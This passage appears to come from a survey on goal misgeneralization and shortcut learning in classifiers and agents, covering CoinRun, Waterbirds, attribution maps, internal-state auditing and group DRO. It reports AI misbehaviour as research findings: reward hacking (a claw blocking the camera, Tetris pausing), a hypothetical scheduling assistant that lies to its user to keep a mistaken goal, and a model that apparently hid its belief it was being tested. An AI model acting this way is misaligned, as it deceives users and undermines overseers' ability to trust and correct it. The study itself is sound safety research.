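τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. R is a possible goal, written as a reward function, and d is a possible device. The weights η express how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the system act. p_agt(τ) is the probability that a goal-seeking agent would produce the run, averaged over the goals it might have, and p_dev(τ) is the same for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there.

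Langosco and colleagues computed both quantities on a grid of 20 × 20 squares, where each move goes up, down, left or right. Every accessible square was equally likely in advance to be the goal. The agents make some random moves on the way to their goal, and the calculation averages over how often they do so, so an agent that moves imperfectly still counts as an agent. The devices react only to the kind of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal).

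| Type of run | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting: goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

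A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing runs, the gap of 15.9 means that the behaviour is about eight million times (e^15.9) more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Neither explanation fits the capability failure well. A given sequence of fifty random choices among four directions has a probability of one in 4^50, and the negative log of that is 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device explanation therefore did about as well as guessing, and it won because the agent explanation did slightly worse.

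The misgeneralizing runs and the robust runs have the same probability, 0.9999. The calculation can therefore show that a system is pursuing a goal, but the low reward is needed to show that the goal is the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues scripted these runs rather than taking them from a trained network. The misgeneralizing policy took the shortest path to the old goal, and the failing one moved at random unless it came across the old route. The table therefore shows that the formula separates two clear-cut cases, but not how it would classify the messier behaviour of a real agent. The researchers concede that useful weights over goals are hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and for CoinRun they relied on watching the agent.

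### Being able to do the intended task

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training briefly on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

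- the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

An unintended rule can count as a goal even if the model has no internal representation of that goal or anything like a desire for it. But Shah and colleagues ask that their examples involve a non-trivial task on which the model scores near-optimally, since otherwise almost any behaviour would count as pursuing some goal.

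The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Suppose an agent heads for the corner of a maze because its network cannot detect cheese. It would be an agent with low reward, so it would pass the agents-and-devices test, but Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability.

They describe their account of capability as provisional, and it leaves a lot unspecified. In their flight-booking example, they assume that quick tuning means changing the program's three weights by hand. On that assumption, the program is capable of booking the most expensive flight but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no input for that. With a large network, it is much less clear how much tuning still counts as "quick".

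### Four cases

CoinRun fits both definitions reasonably well. The agent gets past enemies and obstacles it has never seen, always in the same direction, and a goal explains this more easily than a list of reactions does. Its ability to do the intended task is less certain than it looks. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it reached coins only by accident. The agent could clearly run and jump, but showing that it could find coins would require briefly fine-tuning it on levels where the coin had moved. Shah and colleagues instead trained new agents on more varied levels.

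Researchers have run something close to the tuning test on Waterbirds. The last layer of a network turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that retraining only that layer greatly improved the worst-group accuracy of ordinarily trained Waterbirds networks, so the earlier layers had evidently learned a good deal about birds. In similar experiments with stacked pictures, the core feature could still be read from the internal features of networks with a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

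The typical Waterbirds classifier seems capable of the intended task, but not every classifier is. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), a network learns the core features well in ordinary training only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, training can leave it with worse features than it had before.

This example fits less well with the other half of the definition, which requires behavior consistent with another goal. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM classified 60.0% of the worst group correctly. There are only two labels, and the background in that group is associated with the wrong one, so the networks chose the label that matched the background 40% of the time. They were mediocre at classifying these images by bird and even worse at classifying them by background. A pure background rule would be consistent with another goal, but the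 real networks' behavior was consistent with neither goal.

Shah and colleagues write that the problem of spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and they give the skin-lesion classifier as one example. Narla and colleagues had noticed that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as "detect tumors", the misgeneralized goal as "detect rulers" and the capability as "image feature detection".

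This is a weak case by their own definition, because a classifier that is more likely to answer "malignant" when a ruler is present is far from a near-optimal ruler detector. The listed capability is also too general, since the relevant question under the definition is whether the classifier could quickly learn to tell malignant lesions from benign ones without relying on the ruler. In another of their examples, which fits better, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there wasn't, regardless of the animal.

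The fourth case involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Nobody adjusted Gopher's parameters for this task, so the ten samples served as the training data. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, asking as many questions as it needed. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied 6, it answered 8.

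Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The model could clearly do the sum, and it wasn't just copying the two questions in each sample, because then it would have failed on expressions with one or three unknowns. This case fits their definition better than the ruler does. But the model learned nothing from its question, since the expression already contained the 6. The same behaviour can be described without mentioning an aim, by the rule that a question always follows a request to evaluate.

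### Whether "detect the ruler" is a goal

Attributing a goal to a system is useful when the same end requires different actions in different circumstances. If we say the CoinRun agent is heading for the right-hand end of the level, we can predict that it will jump over a crate in one level and dodge a monster in another. Saying that the classifier is trying to detect rulers lets us predict only that it will answer "malignant" when there is a ruler, which we could already predict from the rule.

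MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this more precise in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They also start from Dennett. They score a system by how much better one can predict its decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives its actual moves an average log-probability of 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69.

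MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A classifier cannot put rulers into photographs, so it has no goal-directedness towards rulers being there. If we instead took its goal to be making the label match the ruler, and it managed this 80% of the time, it would score 0.19, the same as the mouse. But that goal is partly about the classifier's own output, and they warn that with a flexible enough choice of goals, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful, which makes it hard to read much into "What's 6?".

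Other accounts are stricter. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats adapting to new circumstances as a core feature of goal-directedness, along with choosing actions for their consequences. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say a policy has internally represented goals when it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The skin-lesion classifier meets neither standard. Its output may lead to a biopsy, but nothing suggests that the output would change if biopsies had different results.

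It isn't obvious that the CoinRun agent meets this stricter standard either. Langosco and colleagues tested it in levels where it could pass through the wall at the end, and it kept moving right, through the wall, every time it got there (n = 114). Yet the network's "critic", the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. If the agent had been choosing moves to reach the states its critic rated highest, it would have stopped there or turned back. So "move right" describes where the agent goes well, but the experiment gives no reason to think the network represents that destination.

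The broad view of Shah and colleagues still has some merit. In both kinds of case, the feedback was correct, the data fit more than one rule, and the learner acquired an unintended one. A classifier's failure can also be systematic. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars, and they describe such errors as a failure to generalize "in the intended direction" rather than a failure to generalize at all. This is close to what Langosco and colleagues mean by competent misgeneralization.

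But orderly errors don't make it any easier to say whether a classifier's capability or its goal failed. In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues identify capability roughly with understanding how the environment works, and the goal with the reward function. An agent can have the capability but the wrong goal, as when it can get anywhere in a maze but goes to the wrong place. A classifier has no environment to navigate. Langosco and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still alter a network's answer. One can say that the network fails to recognize the object, or that it succeeds in reading a faint pattern that predicted the label in training. Both descriptions fit the same errors, and it's hard to see what further test of the classifier's labels would decide between them.

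The position of Langosco and colleagues therefore seems better for classifiers. Shah and colleagues are right that the same gap in the training data can produce both failures, but "detect the ruler" is a goal only in the sense that any rule is. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that nobody should credit a model with a sophisticated ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its results. They were writing about abilities, but the advice is equally good for goals.

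A system trained by reinforcement learning can, like a classifier, learn an unintended rule that isn't clearly an unintended goal. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions with the help of tools. In training, factual questions came with a particular pair of tags and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required running Python code. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent called the search tool. The agent acts and learned from rewards, but its mistake looks like the ruler case, with a cue in the input triggering the wrong response. Evidence of a wrong goal would be the agent continuing to try to search after the first attempt failed, or finding another way to do it. Brown and Young's maze experiments come closer to such evidence, because their agents made largely consistent choices between objects and had to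 find a new route to them each time.

### Why competence changes the harm

The clearest evidence that a competent failure can be worse than an incompetent one comes from an agent whose designers weren't trying to produce either kind of failure. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each incorrect one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot, although it got no reward for following, and to remember the order after the bot left.

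Shah and colleagues tested this agent under two shifts. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and lost more and more reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, and this one scored far lower. Its observations included its recent rewards, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong.

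CoinRun doesn't show this kind of harm. Running past the coin earns nothing, which is also what the designers would get if they never switched the agent on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a way to keep such cases apart. Their baseline value, V_base, is what the designers can expect if nobody deploys the agent. An agent can fall short of the best possible result and still beat this baseline, in which case it is useful. Below the baseline it does damage. To say how much, they add an orthogonal value, V_orth, which is roughly what the designers could expect from a simple course of events unrelated to anything they want. (In the video game Minecraft, this might be a world of randomly arranged blocks where a player had been building a city.) Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

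V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base

In their small-grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 9 is helpful even if 20 was possible, while one that achieves 3.9 leaves the designers with half of what they would have had without it. The definition doesn't cover why an agent would fall that far. One cause may be the agent's competence, since the agent in the anti-expert case needed its skill at navigation to lose as much as it did.

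Classifiers, like agents, can do worse than chance. A classifier that relies only on the background does so on the minority groups of Waterbirds. But a wrong label doesn't change the next image, and the damage depends on what people do with the labels. An agent's mistakes can add up, because each action takes it to a new situation where it keeps pursuing the same wrong thing.

Ngo and colleagues argue that some improvements could make matters worse. They consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which states different sequences of actions would lead to, and a reward model estimates how good those states are. The policy then picks the sequence that the reward model rates highest. A better transition model would probably make the policy less likely to fail through incompetence, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it would also make the policy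 better at reaching the wrong states.

Ngo and colleagues are arguing about a type of design, and they claim only that this could happen. Within those limits, the argument seems sound. It also makes it harder to treat goal misgeneralization as an ordinary reliability problem, since a method that improves performance on most unfamiliar inputs might do so by strengthening the abilities a system would use to pursue a wrong goal.

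Shah and colleagues imagine a more capable system, a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings with friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. A crude program with the same mistaken goal might book a table anyway, but it couldn't stop Alice from cancelling. The assistant in their story defends that goal by talking her out of the video call, falsely assuring her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

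### Faulty rewards

In all of these cases, the training signal was right, so none of them involves reward misspecification. To separate that problem from goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers want, what they wrote down as a reward or loss, and what the trained system appears to pursue. Reward misspecification is a gap between the designers' wishes and the written objective, while goal misgeneralization is a gap between that objective and the system's behaviour. Alignment researchers often call these outer and inner misalignment. Langosco and colleagues give a practical way to tell them apart by the system's score, which is high when it does the wrong thing by exploiting a faulty reward and low when it has misgeneralized its goal.

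Ngo and colleagues describe an example of faulty rewards, in which people rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a simulated claw. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it had grasped the ball. The judges gave it high reward, and more training of the same kind would only have reinforced this behavior.

In a short passage on agents, the 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues gives as its main example an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. They present this as reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a reward function, and conclude that it is difficult to design a reward function without shortcuts. If the objective is to avoid losing, pausing forever achieves it. By contrast, the CoinRun agent found no such loophole, and its reward function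 would have given it nothing for running past the coin.

The same passage mentions robots that train in simulation and then perform poorly in the real world, which Geirhos and colleagues attribute to shortcuts based on details of the simulation. The reward may be correct in these cases, but the usual result is a loss of performance. The review therefore covers faulty rewards and lost skill, but it does not separate out the case where the reward is correct and the agent stays skilled but pursues an unintended goal.

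That case is easy to define when the reward is a few lines of code that apply to every possible level. It is harder to define when the reward is unreliable in situations where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a training method for agents, assumes that designers have a reliable reward in these "distinguishing levels", but concedes that real reward functions may be misspecified there. Designers may not have written a correct reward for a situation they never thought about.

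Human judgements raise the same difficulty. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's preferences between answers. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained mostly on innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. However, OpenAI had told the people who compared answers during training to put helpfulness ahead of the other two aims, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback would be at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judgements on such questions were inconsistent. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how those people would have rated a polite refusal.

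## How unintended rules are detected

A shortcut does well on both the training data and an i.i.d. test, so researchers can't detect it from either score. Instead, they examine which parts of an input the model's answer depends on, or they change the input and see how that affects the answer. The first method is useful for identifying suspected shortcuts and the second for checking them.

### Attribution maps

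An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, the map is an image of the same size in which the important pixels stand out. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made such maps for two image classifiers and found that one was recognizing horses by a copyright tag.

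Two image classifiers had learned twenty categories, including horses, boats and aeroplanes, from a standard benchmark called PASCAL VOC. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns in each region of the picture and applies a simple linear rule to the summary. They seemed about equally good at recognizing horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision here measures how well a classifier ranks pictures containing a horse above pictures without one.

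To make the maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the model's score for "horse", f(x), and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit j with relevance R_j passes it on to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed j. The procedure neither adds nor loses relevance, so the values for all pixels p add up to the score:

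Σ_p R_p = f(x)

Suppose the score is 9, and one hidden unit contributed 6 points and another contributed 3. If the first unit got 2 from pixel A and 1 from pixel B, A receives 4 of that unit's 6 points and B receives 2. If the second unit got everything from B, B also receives that unit's 3 points. A ends up with 4 points and B with 5, so the total is still 9.

The map of a typical horse picture highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark. The test pictures had the tags too, so the classifier's test accuracy did not reveal that it relied on them.

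Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits are more informative than the map because they show that the tag changed the classifier's output in both pictures.

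### Sorting the maps

The tag can't be the classifier's whole rule for horses, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Finding the rest of the rule by hand would mean looking through thousands of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of this work with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis. It computes a map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups them by similarity. The grouping method also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive ones indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at only a few groups.

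The horse maps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of show jumping. In the other two it relied on the tag, in upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The classifier therefore had several rules for "horse", some more relevant than others, and its overall accuracy figure did not distinguish between them.

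The procedure also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the oblong ones by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced an even strip of blue sky, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all twenty categories by eye and missed the shortcut.

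Grouping the maps reduces the need to suspect a particular cue in advance, but someone still has to judge which groups are suspicious. This is easy for a copyright tag, harder for hurdles, which do appear with horses in many photographs, and harder still for a medical image if nobody knows which features should matter. The procedure also compares maps by where the relevance lies, so it is best at finding cues that occupy their own part of the image. If a classifier uses an animal's colour instead of its shape, the maps for the two rules may look much the same because both cues are in the same pixels.

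### Removing a cue and setting cues against each other

Cutting the tag out of the picture is a removal test, as was putting blinders on Clever Hans. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car is a conflict test, because the tag and the rest of the picture then point to different answers.

Removal tests can be uninformative. If every background in the Waterbirds test set were replaced with plain grey, a rule based only on background would label every image "landbird" because none would show water. Since 4,510 of the 5,794 test images show landbirds, the rule would still score 78%. A researcher might attribute the 22-point shortfall to the odd appearance of the pictures, which is a real possibility with any edited image. If each bird appeared on the wrong background instead, the same rule would score 0%, which odd-looking pictures could not explain. The minority groups in Waterbirds provide this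 kind of conflict test, so worst-group accuracy reveals the problem.

In a conflict test, though, the model must be able to perceive both cues. In the maze that set a yellow gem against a red line, shrinking the screen often made the line invisible. A model may also choose neither of the answers the test sets against each other. The Fisher vector classifier recognized boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck lying on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and answered "aeroplane". The neural network found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck.

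Another check is to estimate how accurate a model could be using only the spurious feature. On data like the Waterbirds training set, the background alone is enough for 95% accuracy, so the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached with ordinary training is only 2.3 points better than a rule that ignores the bird. This baseline is easy to compute, and it shows that a high score is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. It doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut, since a classifier that relies only on the bird could also score 97.3%. Distinguishing the two requires breaking the correlation between bird and background.

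### The same tests on an agent

When an agent fails, it also matters whether the failure comes from lost skill. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often agents died or got stuck on ordinary levels and how often they ran past a misplaced coin to the end of the level. The reward alone would not have distinguished these two failures.

Moving the coin away from the end of the level is a conflict test between the two. It shows that the agent mostly doesn't pursue the coin, but not whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. The levels with a permeable wall separated these two goals.

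| Level | Goal "reach the coin" | Goal "reach the wall" | Goal "move right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end | ran to the end |
| Coin in a random place | goes to the coin | runs to the end | runs to the end | generally ran to the end |
| Permeable end wall | goes to the coin | stays at the wall or returns to it | passes through the wall | passed through it all 114 times it got there |

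Bayes' rule shows why the last test was needed. For two possible goals R₁ and R₂ and an observed run τ,

η(R₁ | τ) / η(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] · [η(R₁) / η(R₂)]

where η(R) is the plausibility of a goal before the run, η(R | τ) its plausibility afterwards, and p(τ | R) the probability of the run if the agent has that goal. As long as the wall is solid, "move right" and "reach the wall" predict the same runs. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and a million more runs would leave the two goals exactly as plausible as before. Now suppose that an agent heading for a permeable wall would still blunder through it half the time, and that one moving right would always go through. If the runs are independent, 114 passages out of 114 favour "move right" by a factor of 2¹¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁴. The 50% is an invented and rather generous figure, but a less generous one would only make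 the factor larger.

Langosco and colleagues also ran a removal test on an internal estimate instead of on behaviour. They compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. These results suggest that the critic had learned to associate reward with the place where the coin used to be.

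The actor, which chooses the moves, shared its image-processing layers with the critic, but it kept going past the spot at the wall that the critic rated highest. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

Goals other than "move right" are also consistent with these tests. Because the agent always starts at the left, it may have learned to move away from the start. It may also have learned to touch the wall once, in which case its training didn't cover what to do afterward, because reaching the coin had always ended the episode. Starting the agent in the middle of a level could help test the first alternative, and other changes could help test the second, but someone has to think of each alternative before designing a test for it.

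Langosco and colleagues relate this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh, whom they cite, distinguished two reasons why it can fail. Some reward functions always favour the same behaviour, as when one gives exactly double the rewards of another. No experiment can tell these apart, but the difference doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. Other reward functions would lead to different behaviour in situations nobody has tried. For detecting wrong goals, only these untried situations matter, and a capable agent in a complicated environment has a great many of them.

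### What a map shows about an agent

Attribution maps could, in principle, reduce the number of rules that might explain an agent's behavior. Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps for a network that played a video version of pinball and found that it ignored the flippers completely. They saw why when they watched the games. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. The game's score rewarded this, so it is a loophole in the reward rather than a misgeneralized goal.

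Lapuschkin and colleagues followed six networks through training on Breakout, in which a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They mapped which pixels affected each network's estimate of its future score. The maps highlighted first the ball, then the paddle, and later the tunnels that good players dig at the sides of the wall to get the ball behind it. They conclude from such maps that the agent "purposely wants to build a tunnel", which seems too strong. The maps show that the tunnel pixels affect the network's estimate, and the games show that it digs tunnels, but neither shows that it digs them in order to get the ball through. One could investigate this by blocking a tunnel and seeing whether the network digs another.

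The CoinRun maps are harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues made them by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. However, the maps did not reliably show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, and buzzsaws, which the agent has to avoid, sometimes appeared to raise it. The researchers therefore looked only at the size of each effect. Size alone doesn't show whether something is a goal, because an agent may be equally sensitive to something it pursues and something it avoids. They concluded only that the wall seemed to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin did, and that the coin might affect it too.

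The method also affects what a map shows. In Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared relevance propagation with a map based on small pixel changes, similar to the one used for CoinRun. The pixel-change map highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself and didn't highlight the tunnels at all. A network may therefore still be using a feature that is missing from one kind of map.

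### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers use newer tools to examine what a language model represents between its input and its output, and some of these tools build on older ones. For example, the J++ lens uses relevance propagation to read out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present it as an early result in *Circuits Updates*. In their tests, it brought out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than two earlier versions did.

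A more ambitious approach describes a model's internal state in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) do this with two copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation h, the list of numbers that a layer produces while the model processes a text, into a short description. The second copy receives only the description and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to carry enough information for the second copy to approximate h.

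Anthropic used the descriptions when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and they revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate trial, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Auditors with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

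Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows that the description picks out the right state, but not that it is right about the state's role. They consider this a serious gap. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second, about the state's role, could be false without making the reconstruction any worse. They compare this to Clever Hans, whose correct answers didn't show how he arrived at them.

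Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which seems to support the view that descriptions which reconstruct well will usually also be true. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the actual text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the measure tracks closeness to the text rather than truth as such. The claims were also all about the text the model had read, while finding a wrong goal would require claims about what the model was doing with that text.

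Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that intervene on a model's internal state. They describe one in which Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have made no difference. This is a cue-conflict test in which the researchers changed an internal state instead of the question.

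Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used their descriptions in a similar way. When a model was about to complete a rhyme, its description included an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the descriptions sometimes identify states that affect behaviour. In another case, they edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's choices changed too. They took this as evidence of what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit might have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The choices could have changed in the same way whether the edit affected a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning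 towards certain answers.

The argument seems right about reconstruction, but the descriptions can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by other methods, and Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions are a good source of hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating what identifies a state from what explains it, and testing a sample of the explanations by intervention. The difficulty is greatest with hidden goals. When researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, they can check whether a tool has found it, but for an ordinary model they have no known answer to check against. For example, it would have been accurate to describe the CoinRun critic as assigning a high value to the wall, but researchers relying on that description would still have predicted the wrong behaviour.

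Large laboratories have scaled back their hopes of understanding models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is becoming a weaker check. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activations directly.

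Even a reliable tool would be better at finding a wrong goal than at ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as hopeful that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, knew about shortcuts, had a method that could reveal them and looked through the maps for every category, but they still missed the strip of blue sky in the aeroplane images the first time.

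## Training classifiers for their worst-off group

Once researchers know which spurious feature a classifier uses, they can change its training so that relying on the feature raises the loss more. In ordinary training, a network can misclassify all 56 images of waterbirds on land with little effect on its average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average over all images.

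### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where g runs over the groups and n_g is the number of training images in group g. A network that is perfect on 4,739 images and wrong on the other 56 does well by the ERM objective and very badly by this one.

The worst group can change from one training step to the next. An earlier algorithm trained at each step on whichever group was then worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the emphasis gradually. It gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates two updates:

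q_g ← q_g · exp(η · ℓ_g), after which all the weights are divided by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ_g

Here ℓ_g is the loss on examples from group g, ∇ℓ_g is its gradient, and η and η_θ are step sizes. A high loss raises a group's weight, and a high weight makes that group's examples change the network more.

The table shows one update of the four weights for Waterbirds. Each starts at 0.25. The losses and the step size of 0.5 are invented.

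| Group | Share of training images | Loss | exp(0.5 · loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.40 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.17 |

Multiplying 0.25 by the numbers in the fourth column gives 0.26, 0.46, 0.68 and 0.29. Dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives the new weights. The 56 waterbirds on land now have 40% of the weight instead of the 1.2% they have under ERM, and each of them counts about 160 times as much as a landbird on land. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise their share to 56%. As the network gets better at classifying them, their loss falls and the other groups' weights catch up.

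The real algorithm draws examples from randomly chosen groups, so the weights move less smoothly than this. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

### Why large networks need strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With ordinary settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On Waterbirds, group DRO did better than ERM, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM.

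This happens because a large network can memorize the exceptions, which brings its training loss close to zero in all four groups. Since exp(0) = 1, the group weights stop changing, and the largest group loss is already about as low as it can be.

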